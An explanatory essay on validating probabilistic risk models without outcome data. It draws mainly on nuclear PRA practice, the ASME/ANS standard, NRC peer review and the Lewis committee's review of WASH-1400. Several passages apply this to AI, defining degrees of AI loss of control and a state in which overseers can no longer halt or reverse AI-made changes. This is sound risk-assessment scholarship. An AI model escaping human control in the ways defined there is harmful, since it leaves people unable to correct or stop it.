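# Validating risk models without outcome data: quality standards, peer review, model comparison and expert calibration

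## What does it mean to validate a risk model without outcomes?

A risk model sets out the steps by which some harm could arise and gives each step a probability or frequency. Insurers, aircraft designers and public health agencies all build such models, and most of them can test a model by comparing its predictions with outcome data, which are records of how often the harm happens.

Some harms leave almost no records, either because the event is very rare, like a nuclear meltdown, or because the technology is too new to have gone badly wrong. The second reason applies to loss of control over AI, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Someone still has to decide whether to license the reactor or release the AI system, and how far to trust the available risk estimate. Nuclear engineers have faced this problem for half a century and have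 developed checks to use in place of outcome data. How much those checks can establish depends on how the estimates are produced and on what "valid" means.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment arrives at a number

The nuclear industry uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which dates in its full form from the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts break an accident into events, estimate how likely each is and combine the estimates using logic trees. Other industries mostly call the method quantitative risk assessment (QRA), and much of the research on whether it works uses that name.

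In an invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity supply about once in 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Engineers call this loss the initiating event. The plant has two safeguards. Diesel generators should start and power the cooling pumps, but they fail to do so 1 time in 100. If they fail, a pump that runs on the reactor's steam should keep the fuel under water, but it fails 1 time in 50. An event tree starts from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard, according to whether that safeguard works.

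| After the power loss | Multiplication | Frequency per reactor-year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Fuel safe |
| Generators fail, steam pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.00049 | Fuel safe |
| Generators fail, steam pump fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.00001 | Fuel damaged |

So this cause should damage the fuel once in 100,000 reactor-years. A real assessment contains many such trees, one for each initiating event the analysts have thought of, and the total is the sum of the damaging rows across all the trees. The branch probabilities usually come from fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure ("no generator starts") back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would cause it.

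Even the toy version shows where errors can enter. The 1 in 50 is the chance that the pump fails given that the generators have already failed. If one flood can disable both, the right figure may be close to 1, which would raise the accident frequency from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000, even though each machine is as reliable as before on an ordinary day. A tree that nobody drew also adds nothing to the total. Whether a model includes all the ways the harm could arise is called the question of completeness, and it can't be settled by multiplying more carefully.

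Operating experience can check parts of an event tree. As Pasman and Rogers describe in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, an event tree links an initiating event, through branch points that staff can observe (smoke, an alarm, a repair), to end states that range from no damage through a small leak to a disastrous explosion. Analysts can count the mild end states over 20 or 30 years, across a whole industry if one plant has too few, and estimate the branch probabilities from the ratios between the counts. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis lets them pool data from several plants while allowing for differences between them. The probability of the disastrous explosion still has to be extrapolated, and Pasman and Rogers regard experimental validation of such rare, high-impact risks as "virtually impossible".

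### Core damage, and what might correspond to it for AI

The tree above stopped at damaged fuel, but the public cares about death and illness. To estimate those harms, an analyst must also model whether the containment building holds, which way the wind blows, how quickly people leave and what small doses of radiation do to them. Core damage comes earlier and has a narrower physical meaning, so analysts use it as an intermediate end state, an event they estimate in place of the final harm. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the reactor's fuel.

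White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, traces how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used core damage frequency. The Commission set quantitative objectives for public health in a 1986 policy statement, and core damage frequency became one of the surrogates for them, along with the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material. For decades these figures informed decisions without being a formal requirement. When the Commission's staff drafted a licensing rule for advanced reactors that required compliance with the health objectives, the commissioners rejected that part, and the proposed rule that followed left applicants to propose and defend their own risk measure. That freedom is useful in practice because intermediate end states depend on the type of reactor, and "core damage" means little for one whose fuel is already liquid.

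For AI, even the definition of the final harm is unsettled. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions across the literature and found that even the two developed with the widest consultation differ. The International AI Safety Report's definition also includes having no clear path to regaining control, while the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply this. They propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but falls short of the economic threshold at which US agencies treat an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult,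 but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A probability of "loss of control" could refer to any of these degrees, and their probabilities would probably be far apart.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes something closer to core damage, for AI systems at work inside the organisation that runs them. It defines loss of control as a state in which the people in charge can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment, within the time they would need to prevent serious harm. Like core damage, this state precedes the harm, and one can imagine testing for it by ordering a set of changes undone and checking whether they are. But the definition is much vaguer than one based on melted fuel. "Reliably"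 and the time window both require judgement, so two competent analysts could disagree about whether a given incident had reached that state.

### Why waiting for outcomes fails

Suppose that one simply waited. Let p be the chance of the event in a single trial, such as one reactor-year, and suppose that n independent trials go by without it. The probability of so clean a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability has sunk to 5%:

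(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing in this way that core damage is rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year requires 30,000 reactor-years without an event, because the bound 3/n must fall to 0.0001. Four hundred reactors would need 75 years to accumulate that many. A single accident in that time would raise the 3 to about 4.7 and the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. The formula also assumes that p is the same in every trial, so the plants must be comparable. If old and new designs are pooled, the bound applies to an average that may describe neither.

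A single plant's accident record cannot validate a prediction that accidents are very rare. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) notes that if an assessment predicts one accident every million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that the assessment was correct. At that rate, the probability of no accident in forty years is 0.99996. At a rate a thousand times higher, it is still 0.96, so forty years without an accident favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.04.

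AI has even less usable outcome data. Developers replace their leading systems within months, so each system is in service for perhaps half a year. Its successor isn't directly comparable, because it can do more and people connect it to more other systems. The millions of conversations people have with a system count as trials for a fault that strikes at random in any one conversation. But all copies of a system run on the same learned parameters, so a tendency that appears only in certain circumstances would be present in every copy. A million conversations in which those circumstances never arose would provide very little evidence about that tendency.

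### Verification, reliability and validity

Verifying a model means checking that it matches what its builders intended, for example that the code solves the equations and that a fault tree has an "and" gate where the analyst intended one. Pasman and Rogers describe this usage for models of gas clouds and explosions, where verification means checking the computer implementation and validation means comparing the output with experiments. An analyst can verify a PRA without observing the plant, so a verified PRA may still misrepresent it.

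In this literature, reliability means the consistency of a measuring instrument, not whether equipment such as pumps works. Aven (2012), in *Conclusions*, the final chapter of his book on quantitative risk assessment, explains that the instrument here includes the analysts and experts as well as their methods and procedures. When two teams assess the same plant, reliability is the degree to which they reach the same answer. Validity is success at measuring what one set out to measure, which in the simplest case means that the answer is right.

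Rae and colleagues argue that quantitative risk assessment (QRA) is not reliable and therefore cannot be accurate. Their evidence comes from benchmark exercises, in which several teams assess the same system separately. Teams with the same source data estimated the likelihood of the same event (civilian deaths from a gas release), and their estimates commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, in places by as many as six. The conclusion is hard to dispute for QRA as a practice, since at most a few of those teams can have been near the truth and nobody could tell which. It is weaker evidence against any single, tightly specified method, because the teams were free to choose their methods. Close agreement would not have shown that QRA is accurate either, because separate teams can make the same mistake.

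Some decisions need more accurate estimates than others. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that must have fewer than one dangerous fault per million flight hours and has an estimated rate of 0.8 per million. If the estimate is more than 0.2 per million too low, the system fails its target while appearing to meet it. That margin is tiny compared with a disagreement of three orders of magnitude.

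What makes a probability "right" is disputed. In *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, Aven and Heide (2009) distinguish approaches based on relative frequency from Bayesian ones, and argue that reliability and validity mean different things in each. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which the event would occur if the situation could be repeated forever. This true value is unknown, and an estimate is valid if it is close to it. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly the assessor believes something, given what they know, and there is no true value for it to match. Aven and Heide's criteria for validity therefore include V1, the accuracy of the risk numbers compared with the underlying true risk, and V2, which is met if the assigned probabilities adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty about the unknown quantities.

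Their finding on V1, as Rae and colleagues report it, is that the traditional frequency approach is unlikely to meet it in practice and the "probability of frequency" approach definitely does not. In the second approach, analysts spread their degrees of belief over a range of possible true frequencies, and nuclear analysts commonly state their results this way. Aven later worked through three cases (an analysis of accident data, the siting of a liquefied gas plant and the design of a safety system) and concluded that risk assessments do not in general satisfy the criteria of reliability and validity. They do so under certain conditions, and to a degree that depends on the view of risk and the aim of the assessment. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) indicates that people seldom question an analysis that presents plentiful statistics on injuries and deaths in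 a known activity, but that trust becomes an issue once analysts make judgements about the future or about cause and effect. The criteria are therefore easiest to meet where outcome data are abundant and analysts do not need a substitute for them.

An assessor can satisfy V2 by candidly stating her ignorance, but V2 is a weak guarantee because she may describe her own uncertainty faithfully and still be badly informed. Aven and colleagues argue that the analyst's figure depends on background knowledge, including assumptions, and that the decision-maker has to treat this knowledge as a possible source of risk in itself. Rosqvist (2010) replies to Aven and Heide in *On the validation of risk analysis*, with rare and catastrophic events particularly in mind. He accepts part of their scheme, suggests reinterpreting other parts, and turns attention to the mental model that an expert uses to assess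 a probability.

### Ways of checking, and the evidence that they work

Four practical approaches to validation go back to Finnish work on industrial safety in the 1980s: comparison with experience, parallel analysis, peer review and quality assurance. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested two methods of finding hazards. To measure reliability, he had analysts examine the same object independently. He also compared each method's findings with those of other methods, to measure what he called coverage, and with records of real accidents, to measure validity. The analyses produced much that was useful for preventing accidents, but they missed some obvious contributors. Suokas traced many of the omissions to the way the methods guide a search, which is closer to a rule of thumb than to a procedure guaranteed to find every hazard. *Evaluation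 of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (Suokas, 1988) observed that there had been so little scientific evaluation of risk analysis methods that even critics of risk analysis lacked a sound basis for their criticism.

The clearest numbers come from comparison with experience. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants, added 18 from a data bank, and judged which of the contributing causes four standard methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. The overall score was 0.55, meaning that the methods would have missed nearly half of the causes. The score was 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human causes, and 0.33 for causes in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the state of the process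 were the hardest to identify. The true share missed may be larger, since the evaluators already knew what had happened when they judged what an analyst would have foreseen. The figures also measure only whether a cause would be included in the model, not whether its probability would be right.

*Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) uses parallel analysis to try to validate a method for offshore oil and gas installations. The method keeps updating a risk estimate from indicators of how well the safety barriers are working. The paper compares this method's estimates with those of an established method from the same industry, which also turns weighted indicator scores into a risk figure. The comparison can show which method reacts more sharply to change and which is more cautious, but it can't show the true risk. It is feasible because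 the two methods are similar, but that similarity also means they could both be wrong in the same way.

Peer reviewers draw on their experience with the technology or the method, but they have no known correct answers to check an assessment against. Rae and colleagues point out that judging whether an assessment meets the intent of a standard also depends on expertise, in a field prone to subtle error. Pasman and Rogers still recommend independent review, with the caveat that it can raise credibility but cannot guarantee anything.

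Quality assurance examines the process of a risk analysis rather than its result. In *The quality assessment of safety analysis*, Rouhiainen (1990) devised a checklist for doing this and, unusually, tested it. Different assessors independently applied it to the same analysis, and he compared the deficiencies it exposed with critical incidents and accidents from the analysed activity. The checklist could reveal deficiencies, but because his time and resources were limited, he offered this only as a basis for further research.

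Little further research followed. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, reviewed theoretical views of validity, frameworks for validating a particular analysis and the evidence that analyses are valid for their stated purposes. They found that industries use quantitative risk analysis (QRA) widely in design, licensing and operation, but that academic work on its validity and validation is much scarcer. A few years earlier, Rae and colleagues had searched systematically for empirical tests of QRA and found very little direct evidence for or against it. Most of what they found discussed the lack of evidence. One claim, that fault trees underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude", came from a hypothetical remark. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 articles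 published in the journal *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019 and found no relationship between how often researchers considered validation and their industry, their country or the type of model.

Rae and colleagues think that QRA, done well, probably helps engineers design safer systems, and they do not conclude that people should stop using it. But they say nobody has tested whether it does this better than cheaper methods without numbers, and they reject the claim that its final number is accurate. A check may therefore give good grounds for using a model to find a plant's weak points but poor grounds for believing its final number.

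Of the approaches that began with Suokas, only comparison with experience brings in facts from outside the circle of analysts, and it is largely missing for a reactor's core damage frequency or for loss of control. Nuclear engineering relies on four substitutes. A quality standard sets out what a sound PRA must contain and what its builders must be able to justify. In peer review, qualified people who did not build the model examine it. In a benchmark exercise, several teams model the same system separately and compare their results. Seed questions test the judgement of the experts who supply the probabilities, by asking for answers that the organiser knows and they do not.

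## What does a quality standard for a risk model check?

The owner of a US nuclear plant may want to use its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to justify a change, such as keeping a generator out of service for longer. The owner must first satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the PRA is sound enough for that purpose. Owners usually do this by showing that the PRA meets a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish jointly. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 explains when its staff will accept such a PRA. Revision 3 of the guide, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), replaces the older term "technical adequacy" with "acceptability". Following the guide is voluntary, and an owner may make the case in another way.

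ASME did not publish the first version of the standard until 2002, 27 years after the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC endorsed it, with some changes, in a version of the guide dated February 2004. The agency had been encouraging the use of PRA in all regulatory matters since 1995, so for years plants and their regulator relied on these models without agreed criteria for a sound one. Writing such a standard means recording what competent practitioners already do. That requires a stock of past models, which the builders of AI risk models do not yet have.

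### Elements, requirements and categories

Revision 3 endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, which applies to reactors running at power. The standard covers accidents up to core damage (a "Level 1" PRA) and, in a limited way, up to a large early release of radioactive material. Separate parts deal with equipment failures and human errors inside the plant, internal floods, fires, earthquakes, high winds, external floods and other hazards. A Level 1 PRA has seven technical elements, and the invented plant that loses its outside electricity once in 20 years can illustrate them.

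| Technical element | What the analysts must work out | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event analysis | What could disturb the plant enough to need a safety response | Loss of outside electricity |
| Success criteria analysis | The least that has to work to protect the fuel | The generators or the steam pump |
| Accident sequence analysis | How events can unfold from there | The three rows of the event tree |
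| Systems analysis | Which combinations of failures disable a safeguard | The fault tree for "no generator starts" |
| Parameter estimation | How often each thing happens or fails | 0.05 a year, 1 in 100, 1 in 50 |
| Human reliability analysis | Which human errors matter, and how likely they are | The crew fails to restart the pump by hand |
| Quantification | The total | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years |

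For each element, the standard has a few high-level requirements, which state the objective in general terms and leave the approach open. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements, which are the minimum that analysts must do to achieve it. For example, one supporting requirement for initiating events is that analysts search every system in the plant, and its subsystems where necessary, for failures that could start an accident.

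Some supporting requirements differ by capability category. Category I is the minimum, Category II is current good practice and Category III requires more. The categories differ in how detailed the model is, how far it uses the plant's own data instead of generic data, and how realistically it represents the plant's response. In the search for initiating events, Category III adds a failure modes and effects analysis (an examination of how each component could fail and what would follow) or a similar systematic process.

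A category applies to a single requirement, so the same PRA can reach Category II on some requirements and only Category I on others. The NRC expects Category II to be enough for most uses, but it gives an example where good practice is not enough. PRAs do not normally model pipe failures, so a plant that wants to change how it inspects and repairs its pipes must add those failures to its PRA.

### One requirement, from text to verdict

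Suppose that the crew of the invented plant could repair a failed generator before the fuel overheats. If the analysts assume that repair succeeds half the time, the estimated accident frequency falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 reactor-years. This assumption needs a check because it lowers the estimate without any change to the plant. Under the standard's supporting requirement SY-A24, analysts may count on repair only if an adequate analysis or a body of data justifies it. Under a second requirement, DA-C15, analysts must also collect records of past repairs.

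The NRC staff had technical objections to how the 2009 edition handled repair. Its wording might have let a plant use the industry's repair records instead of its own. The staff changed it so that analysts start with the plant's own experience and turn to the industry's when the plant has too little data, which the staff thought likely for equipment such as pumps. The edition also required analysts to collect repair data without specifying what to estimate from it. The staff therefore added requirement DA-D9, under which analysts must estimate the probability that repair comes too late to prevent core damage, for each accident sequence in which the failure appears.

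To meet DA-D9, the analysts need repair times and a deadline. Suppose they find records of 40 generator repairs, and crews finished 10 within two hours and 24 within eight. If the steam pump fails at once, the crew might have two hours, and 30 of the 40 repairs would be too late, a probability of 0.75. If the pump runs for some hours before its batteries give out, the crew might have eight hours, and the probability falls to 0.4. A single figure of 0.5 for both sequences would not meet the requirement. In the event tree's sequence, the pump fails at once, so the right multiplier is 0.75, and the accident frequency rises from 1 in 200,000 reactor-years to 1 in 133,000.

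Peer reviewers decide whether the PRA meets each requirement. A requirement like this one applies wherever repair appears in the PRA, so they may find it met in some places and not in others. Under the NRC's rule, they count it as met if the analysts satisfied it in most cases and the exceptions are isolated oversights, but not if the analysts systematically failed to address it. Either way, the plant must correct each lapse or show that it does not matter for the intended use, and must document what it did. If a requirement is still unmet when the plant applies to the NRC, the plant must justify this with a sensitivity study, which reruns the model with the doubtful item changed to see whether the leading accident sequences change too.

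This procedure would catch an analyst who made up the 0.5. It is much less likely to catch the subtler mistake of assuming that 40 repairs on ordinary days predict how fast a crew would work in a darkened plant after an earthquake. The analysts could document this doubt, but no rule in the standard could resolve it.

Requirements on human error leave even more to judgement. When analysts estimate how likely a crew is to fail at a task during an accident, Category I requires them to consider how complex the response is, and Categories II and III also require them to consider how clear the signals to the crew are. The NRC staff found both terms too loose and defined them further. Complexity includes noticing and diagnosing the problem as well as carrying out the response, and clarity refers to how well the signals support diagnosis in that particular accident. Two careful analysts could still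 disagree about the clarity of the same control panel and produce different probabilities that both meet the requirement. When the NRC evaluated the common methods for estimating human error, it focused on how much guidance each gave for following good practices that closely parallel the standard. A method could do well in that evaluation and still give poor estimates of how often crews make mistakes.

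### What the regulator can skip

The NRC staff reviewed each requirement in the 2009 edition. They accepted many as written, clarified others, and attached a qualification where they had a technical concern, as with repair. If a plant's PRA meets the standard with these changes, and peer reviewers have confirmed this through a process the NRC also endorses, the staff may assume that the analysis is technically correct. They do not review the underlying model in detail, apart from an occasional audit.

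This lets the staff concentrate on what the peer reviewers flagged and on the key assumptions, which are the ones that could change the results enough to change the decision. The plant must identify these assumptions in its application and include the reviewers' assessment of them. This saves a lot of work because one PRA can support many applications and the staff do not have to re-examine it each time. They can still do a deeper review when a request is unusual or a method is new.

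The standard has changed since 2020, and the NRC has been slow to update its guide to match. ASME and ANS published a new edition of the standard in 2022, and ASME (2024) revised that edition in March 2024. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a web page last updated in March 2025, the staff were still planning a revision of the guide, which they expected would endorse the 2022 edition. An earlier draft, the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), mainly adapted the guide to proposed changes in the licensing rules.

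The NRC issued a separate guide for reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, releasing it for trial use to gain experience with it. *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022) is meant only to "help reduce the need" for an in-depth review, whereas Regulatory Guide 1.200 is meant to remove that need. The more modest aim seems right, since there are far fewer such plants and PRAs to base a standard on.

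### The gap over newly developed methods

A standard built from accepted practice is hard to apply to a method that nobody has used before. The 2009 edition neither defined such methods nor set requirements for them, so peer reviewers who met one had nothing to check it against. This gap affected the NRC's reviews of applications from plants to base their fire protection on risk estimates, under a code known as NFPA 805. *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody, 2020), a briefing by NRC staff to the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, reports that the reviews became inefficient and that the staff lost confidence that peer review could deal adequately with new methods. The admission is more credible because the staff were criticising a system that their own agency had endorsed.

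The staff were more worried about another use of PRA, in which a plant calculates for itself how long it may keep running while a piece of safety equipment is out of service. This use gives the plant more freedom and relies more on the model. Gilbertson and colleagues explain that, as a stopgap, the NRC imposed a licence condition requiring these plants to get its permission before changing their PRA methods beyond what it had approved. The NRC was therefore checking new methods itself again.

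Revision 3 offered a longer-term answer. Under the definition it adopted, a newly developed method is one that analysts developed separately from current practice or one that fundamentally changes a current method. It also endorsed 6 high-level and 21 supporting requirements that an association of reactor owners had drafted for such methods. Reviewers now examine the method itself, in more depth than the usual sampling allows, and a separate review covers how a particular plant has used it. The NRC also set a stricter rule for open peer-review findings on new methods. A plant may use an ordinary PRA while some findings are still open, as long as it deals with their effect on the application. With a new method, it must close every finding first or submit the method to the NRC.

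The new route is in use. In 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, published a method for estimating how much one human error in an accident raises the chance of another. EPRI (2026) reports that reviewers examined it as a newly developed method in March 2026 and issued their final report in July. The gap had lasted 11 years, from the 2009 edition to Revision 3. Reviewers now have a list of questions to ask about an unfamiliar method, but no outcome data to test its results against.

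### Does meeting the standard make the number right?

The NRC's own guide gives a strong reason to doubt that complying with the standard makes a PRA's results correct. The standard does not prescribe how to meet its requirements, so different analysts can make different assumptions about the same plant and still comply, and the choice may influence the results. Two compliant PRAs of one plant could therefore give different core damage frequencies, and at most one would be correct. A standard can make risk assessment more reliable by narrowing analysts' choices, but this need not make it valid.

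The standard should catch some kinds of error well, including missing scope and careless use of data. Reviewers can compare the PRA with a list of hazards and see, for example, that nobody considered internal flooding. At Category II and above, analysts must combine the plant's own failure records with generic ones by a Bayesian calculation or an equivalent, so that each source counts in proportion to the evidence behind it. Suppose the 1 in 100 failure probability for the invented plant's generators came from industry data worth 100 attempted starts, and the plant itself has recorded 3 failures in 100 starts. The combined estimate is 4 in 200, or 1 in 50, which doubles the accident frequency. An analyst who kept the generic figure would have to explain why. The standard also requires enough documentation for an outsider to trace each number to its source, without which none of the other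 checks would be possible.

The standard requires a systematic search for failure routes, but Suokas found that such searches can miss even obvious contributors to accidents. A PRA must also include common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several machines together, and reviewers can see if they are absent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that analysts mostly represent these failures with two standard families of formulas. One of them, the alpha factor model, uses the shares of failure events in which one, two or more machines failed together. Those shares come mainly from joint failures that have already happened, so they don't reflect a flood that has never yet reached both machines.

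The total can omit even a known hazard, because analysts do not build a detailed model for every hazard on the list. The NRC lets them screen out a hazard if a deliberately pessimistic analysis puts its contribution to core damage below 1 in 1 million per year. They can also screen it out if an event as severe as the plant's design allows for is rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year and would damage the core less than 1 time in 10. These thresholds are sensible, but analysts apply them to estimates. If the accepted method for estimating a hazard is badly wrong, as Japan's method for tsunamis proved to be at Fukushima in 2011, a plant can follow the rule exactly and still leave out one of its largest risks.

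A more serious problem is that the guide relaxes testing where analysts agree, which is where a mistake they share would go unnoticed. It counts an assumption as credible if it has a sound technical basis that the relevant technical community would broadly accept. It defines a key source of uncertainty as an issue on which there is no consensus and on which the choice of approach could affect the decision. Once a plant shows that a key assumption follows a consensus method, the plant may no longer have to run sensitivity studies on that assumption. This is a reasonable way to ration effort, because analysts cannot test everything and the disputed points are a natural place to begin.

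These models also leave out deliberate attacks, though this omission is well known. The guide excludes sabotage and other malevolent acts from the human failures that a PRA must consider, so a PRA can satisfy every requirement even though its total excludes accidents caused on purpose.

The NRC defines acceptability as the ability of a PRA to support a decision, and judges it separately for each use. Defenders of the system can therefore reply that it was never meant to guarantee a correct total for risk. NRC staff weigh the risk figures together with traditional engineering analysis. If a PRA omits a hazard, the plant's operator can compensate with extra precautions, limit the proposed change to what the model covers, or establish an upper limit on the risk the hazard could add.

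The reply is stronger than it may sound, because many decisions depend on the difference between two results. Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants an extra week each year for generator maintenance, during which the chance of having no generator rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. In the model, the added risk is 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.01) × 0.02 × 7/365, or about 8 in 10 million per year. An omitted hazard that would damage the fuel whether or not the generators worked adds the same amount to the risk before and after the change, so it cancels out. The model can therefore give the right answer to the owner's question even if its total is badly wrong. But an omitted flood that cuts the outside supply and also disables the steam pump does not cancel out, because only the generators would then protect the fuel. Omitted hazards also don't cancel out when the question is whether the total risk is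 below some limit.

A PRA written to the standard also records its assumptions, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. That is a large advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion, but it applies only to assumptions the analysts knew they were making, and only if someone competent challenges them. The NRC staff evidently saw these limits. They read the 2009 edition as implying that a peer review was solely an audit of the PRA against the requirements, so they added a sentence requiring reviewers to judge whether the assumptions are appropriate.

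## What does independent peer review of a risk model catch?

The NRC committed itself to peer review in 1979, after an outside committee examined the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) and found its overall risk figures unreliable. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had begun the study in 1972, and it took three years and millions of dollars.

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, its press release gave the chance that someone living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion per year. Critics disputed the study's numbers and its reassuring summary, and Congressman Morris Udall asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead asked seven scientists and engineers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. The group included earlier critics of the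 study, earlier defenders and people who had taken no part in the argument.

### What the Lewis committee found

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method but not the accuracy claimed for its results. They judged event trees and fault trees sound, and the best tool available where analysts have enough data. They also thought the study had done well at identifying the most important kinds of accident, and they urged the NRC to direct its research and inspections accordingly.

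The committee objected mainly to the study's stated uncertainty, which was a factor of 5 for the probability of a core melt. The committee could not tell whether the probability was too high or too low, but it was sure that a factor of 5 was too small. It did not have time to calculate a better one. Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* asked him whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

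One calculation shows how the study's authors came to understate their uncertainty. They needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the reactor. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, three fail together with probability 10⁻¹². If a shared cause disables all of them on 1% of the occasions when one fails, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The authors had no good reason to prefer either model, so they took the geometric mean:

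√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind" and advised analysts in that position to state bounds instead of a single number.

A failure at a German reactor provided a better basis for estimating the risk. During a test, staff found that the shutdown system did not work because the plastic coating on its relays had not cured properly. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks, so the chance that the system fails when needed is roughly (1/659) × (2/52), or 6 × 10⁻⁵. This is four to five times the study's estimate, so the study's estimate was too low, but by much less than the dispute over averages might suggest.

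The committee found other errors by redoing the arithmetic. The study had claimed that strontium leaking through groundwater into a small river would stay well below the legal limit. Using the study's own figures for the leak and the river's flow, the committee got ten times the limit. The earthquake analysis had mistakenly left out the number of pairs of safety systems that could fail together. The study had also "smoothed" the probabilities of radioactive releases by adding to each category a tenth of the probability of its neighbours. This raised the estimated risk for no good reason, and the committee remarked that there would have been an outcry if the smoothing had lowered the estimate.

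The committee could say much less about what the study had left out. It was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by staff contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed, but it did not produce its own estimates. It knew of no type of accident discovered since 1975 that would double or triple the total risk, though some members suspected that one would turn up. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience had already established. The study had also dropped many improbable accident sequences on the grounds that together they added little risk. The committee had no reason to doubt this but did not check it.

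In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response (Hendrie 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stated that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the study to compare designs, but could no longer make its probabilities the main basis for a decision. They also had to send the committee's report to every known recipient of the study. The NRC still supported wider use of PRA and promised to make effective peer review part of its own risk assessment work.

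### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the normal supply of water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The Reactor Safety Study had found that disturbances to normal operation, small losses of coolant and human errors all contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The accident combined all three. It therefore supported the study's ranking of accident types, which the reviewers had endorsed. It was much weaker evidence about the total risk, because it was a single event at a plant the study had not analysed. The study had examined only two reactors in detail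 and extended the results to about 100.

The committee's doubts about fire also look justified. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the NRC later searched 19,400 reports of incidents from 1969 to 1979 and identified 52 with significant risk. Three Mile Island ranked first, and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama ranked second. The study the committee reviewed had treated fire as a negligible cause. But the reviewers already knew about the Browns Ferry fire when they wrote, so they deserve credit for reading the evidence correctly rather than for foresight.

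The seven reviewers did less well on human error. They admitted that none of them had professional expertise in it, and noted that other reviewers had hardly commented on it either. They thought the study had "quite likely" underrated operators' ability to bring an accident under control, and they had been impressed by how the staff at Browns Ferry had improvised. They also acknowledged that operators might make an accident much worse, in ways that are hard to analyse. Operators did make an accident much worse at Three Mile Island, six months after the reviewers reported.

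### How a review works now

Peer review became routine gradually. According to the NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2002), groups of reactor owners had been running their own programme for several years when the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's policy organisation, submitted guidance for it to the NRC in April 2000. The current guidance, NEI 17-07, first appeared as NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS PRA Standard* (2017). It merged separate guides for different hazards, and the NRC endorsed its second revision in Regulatory Guide 1.200. A companion for advanced reactors, NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), describes the same kind of review.

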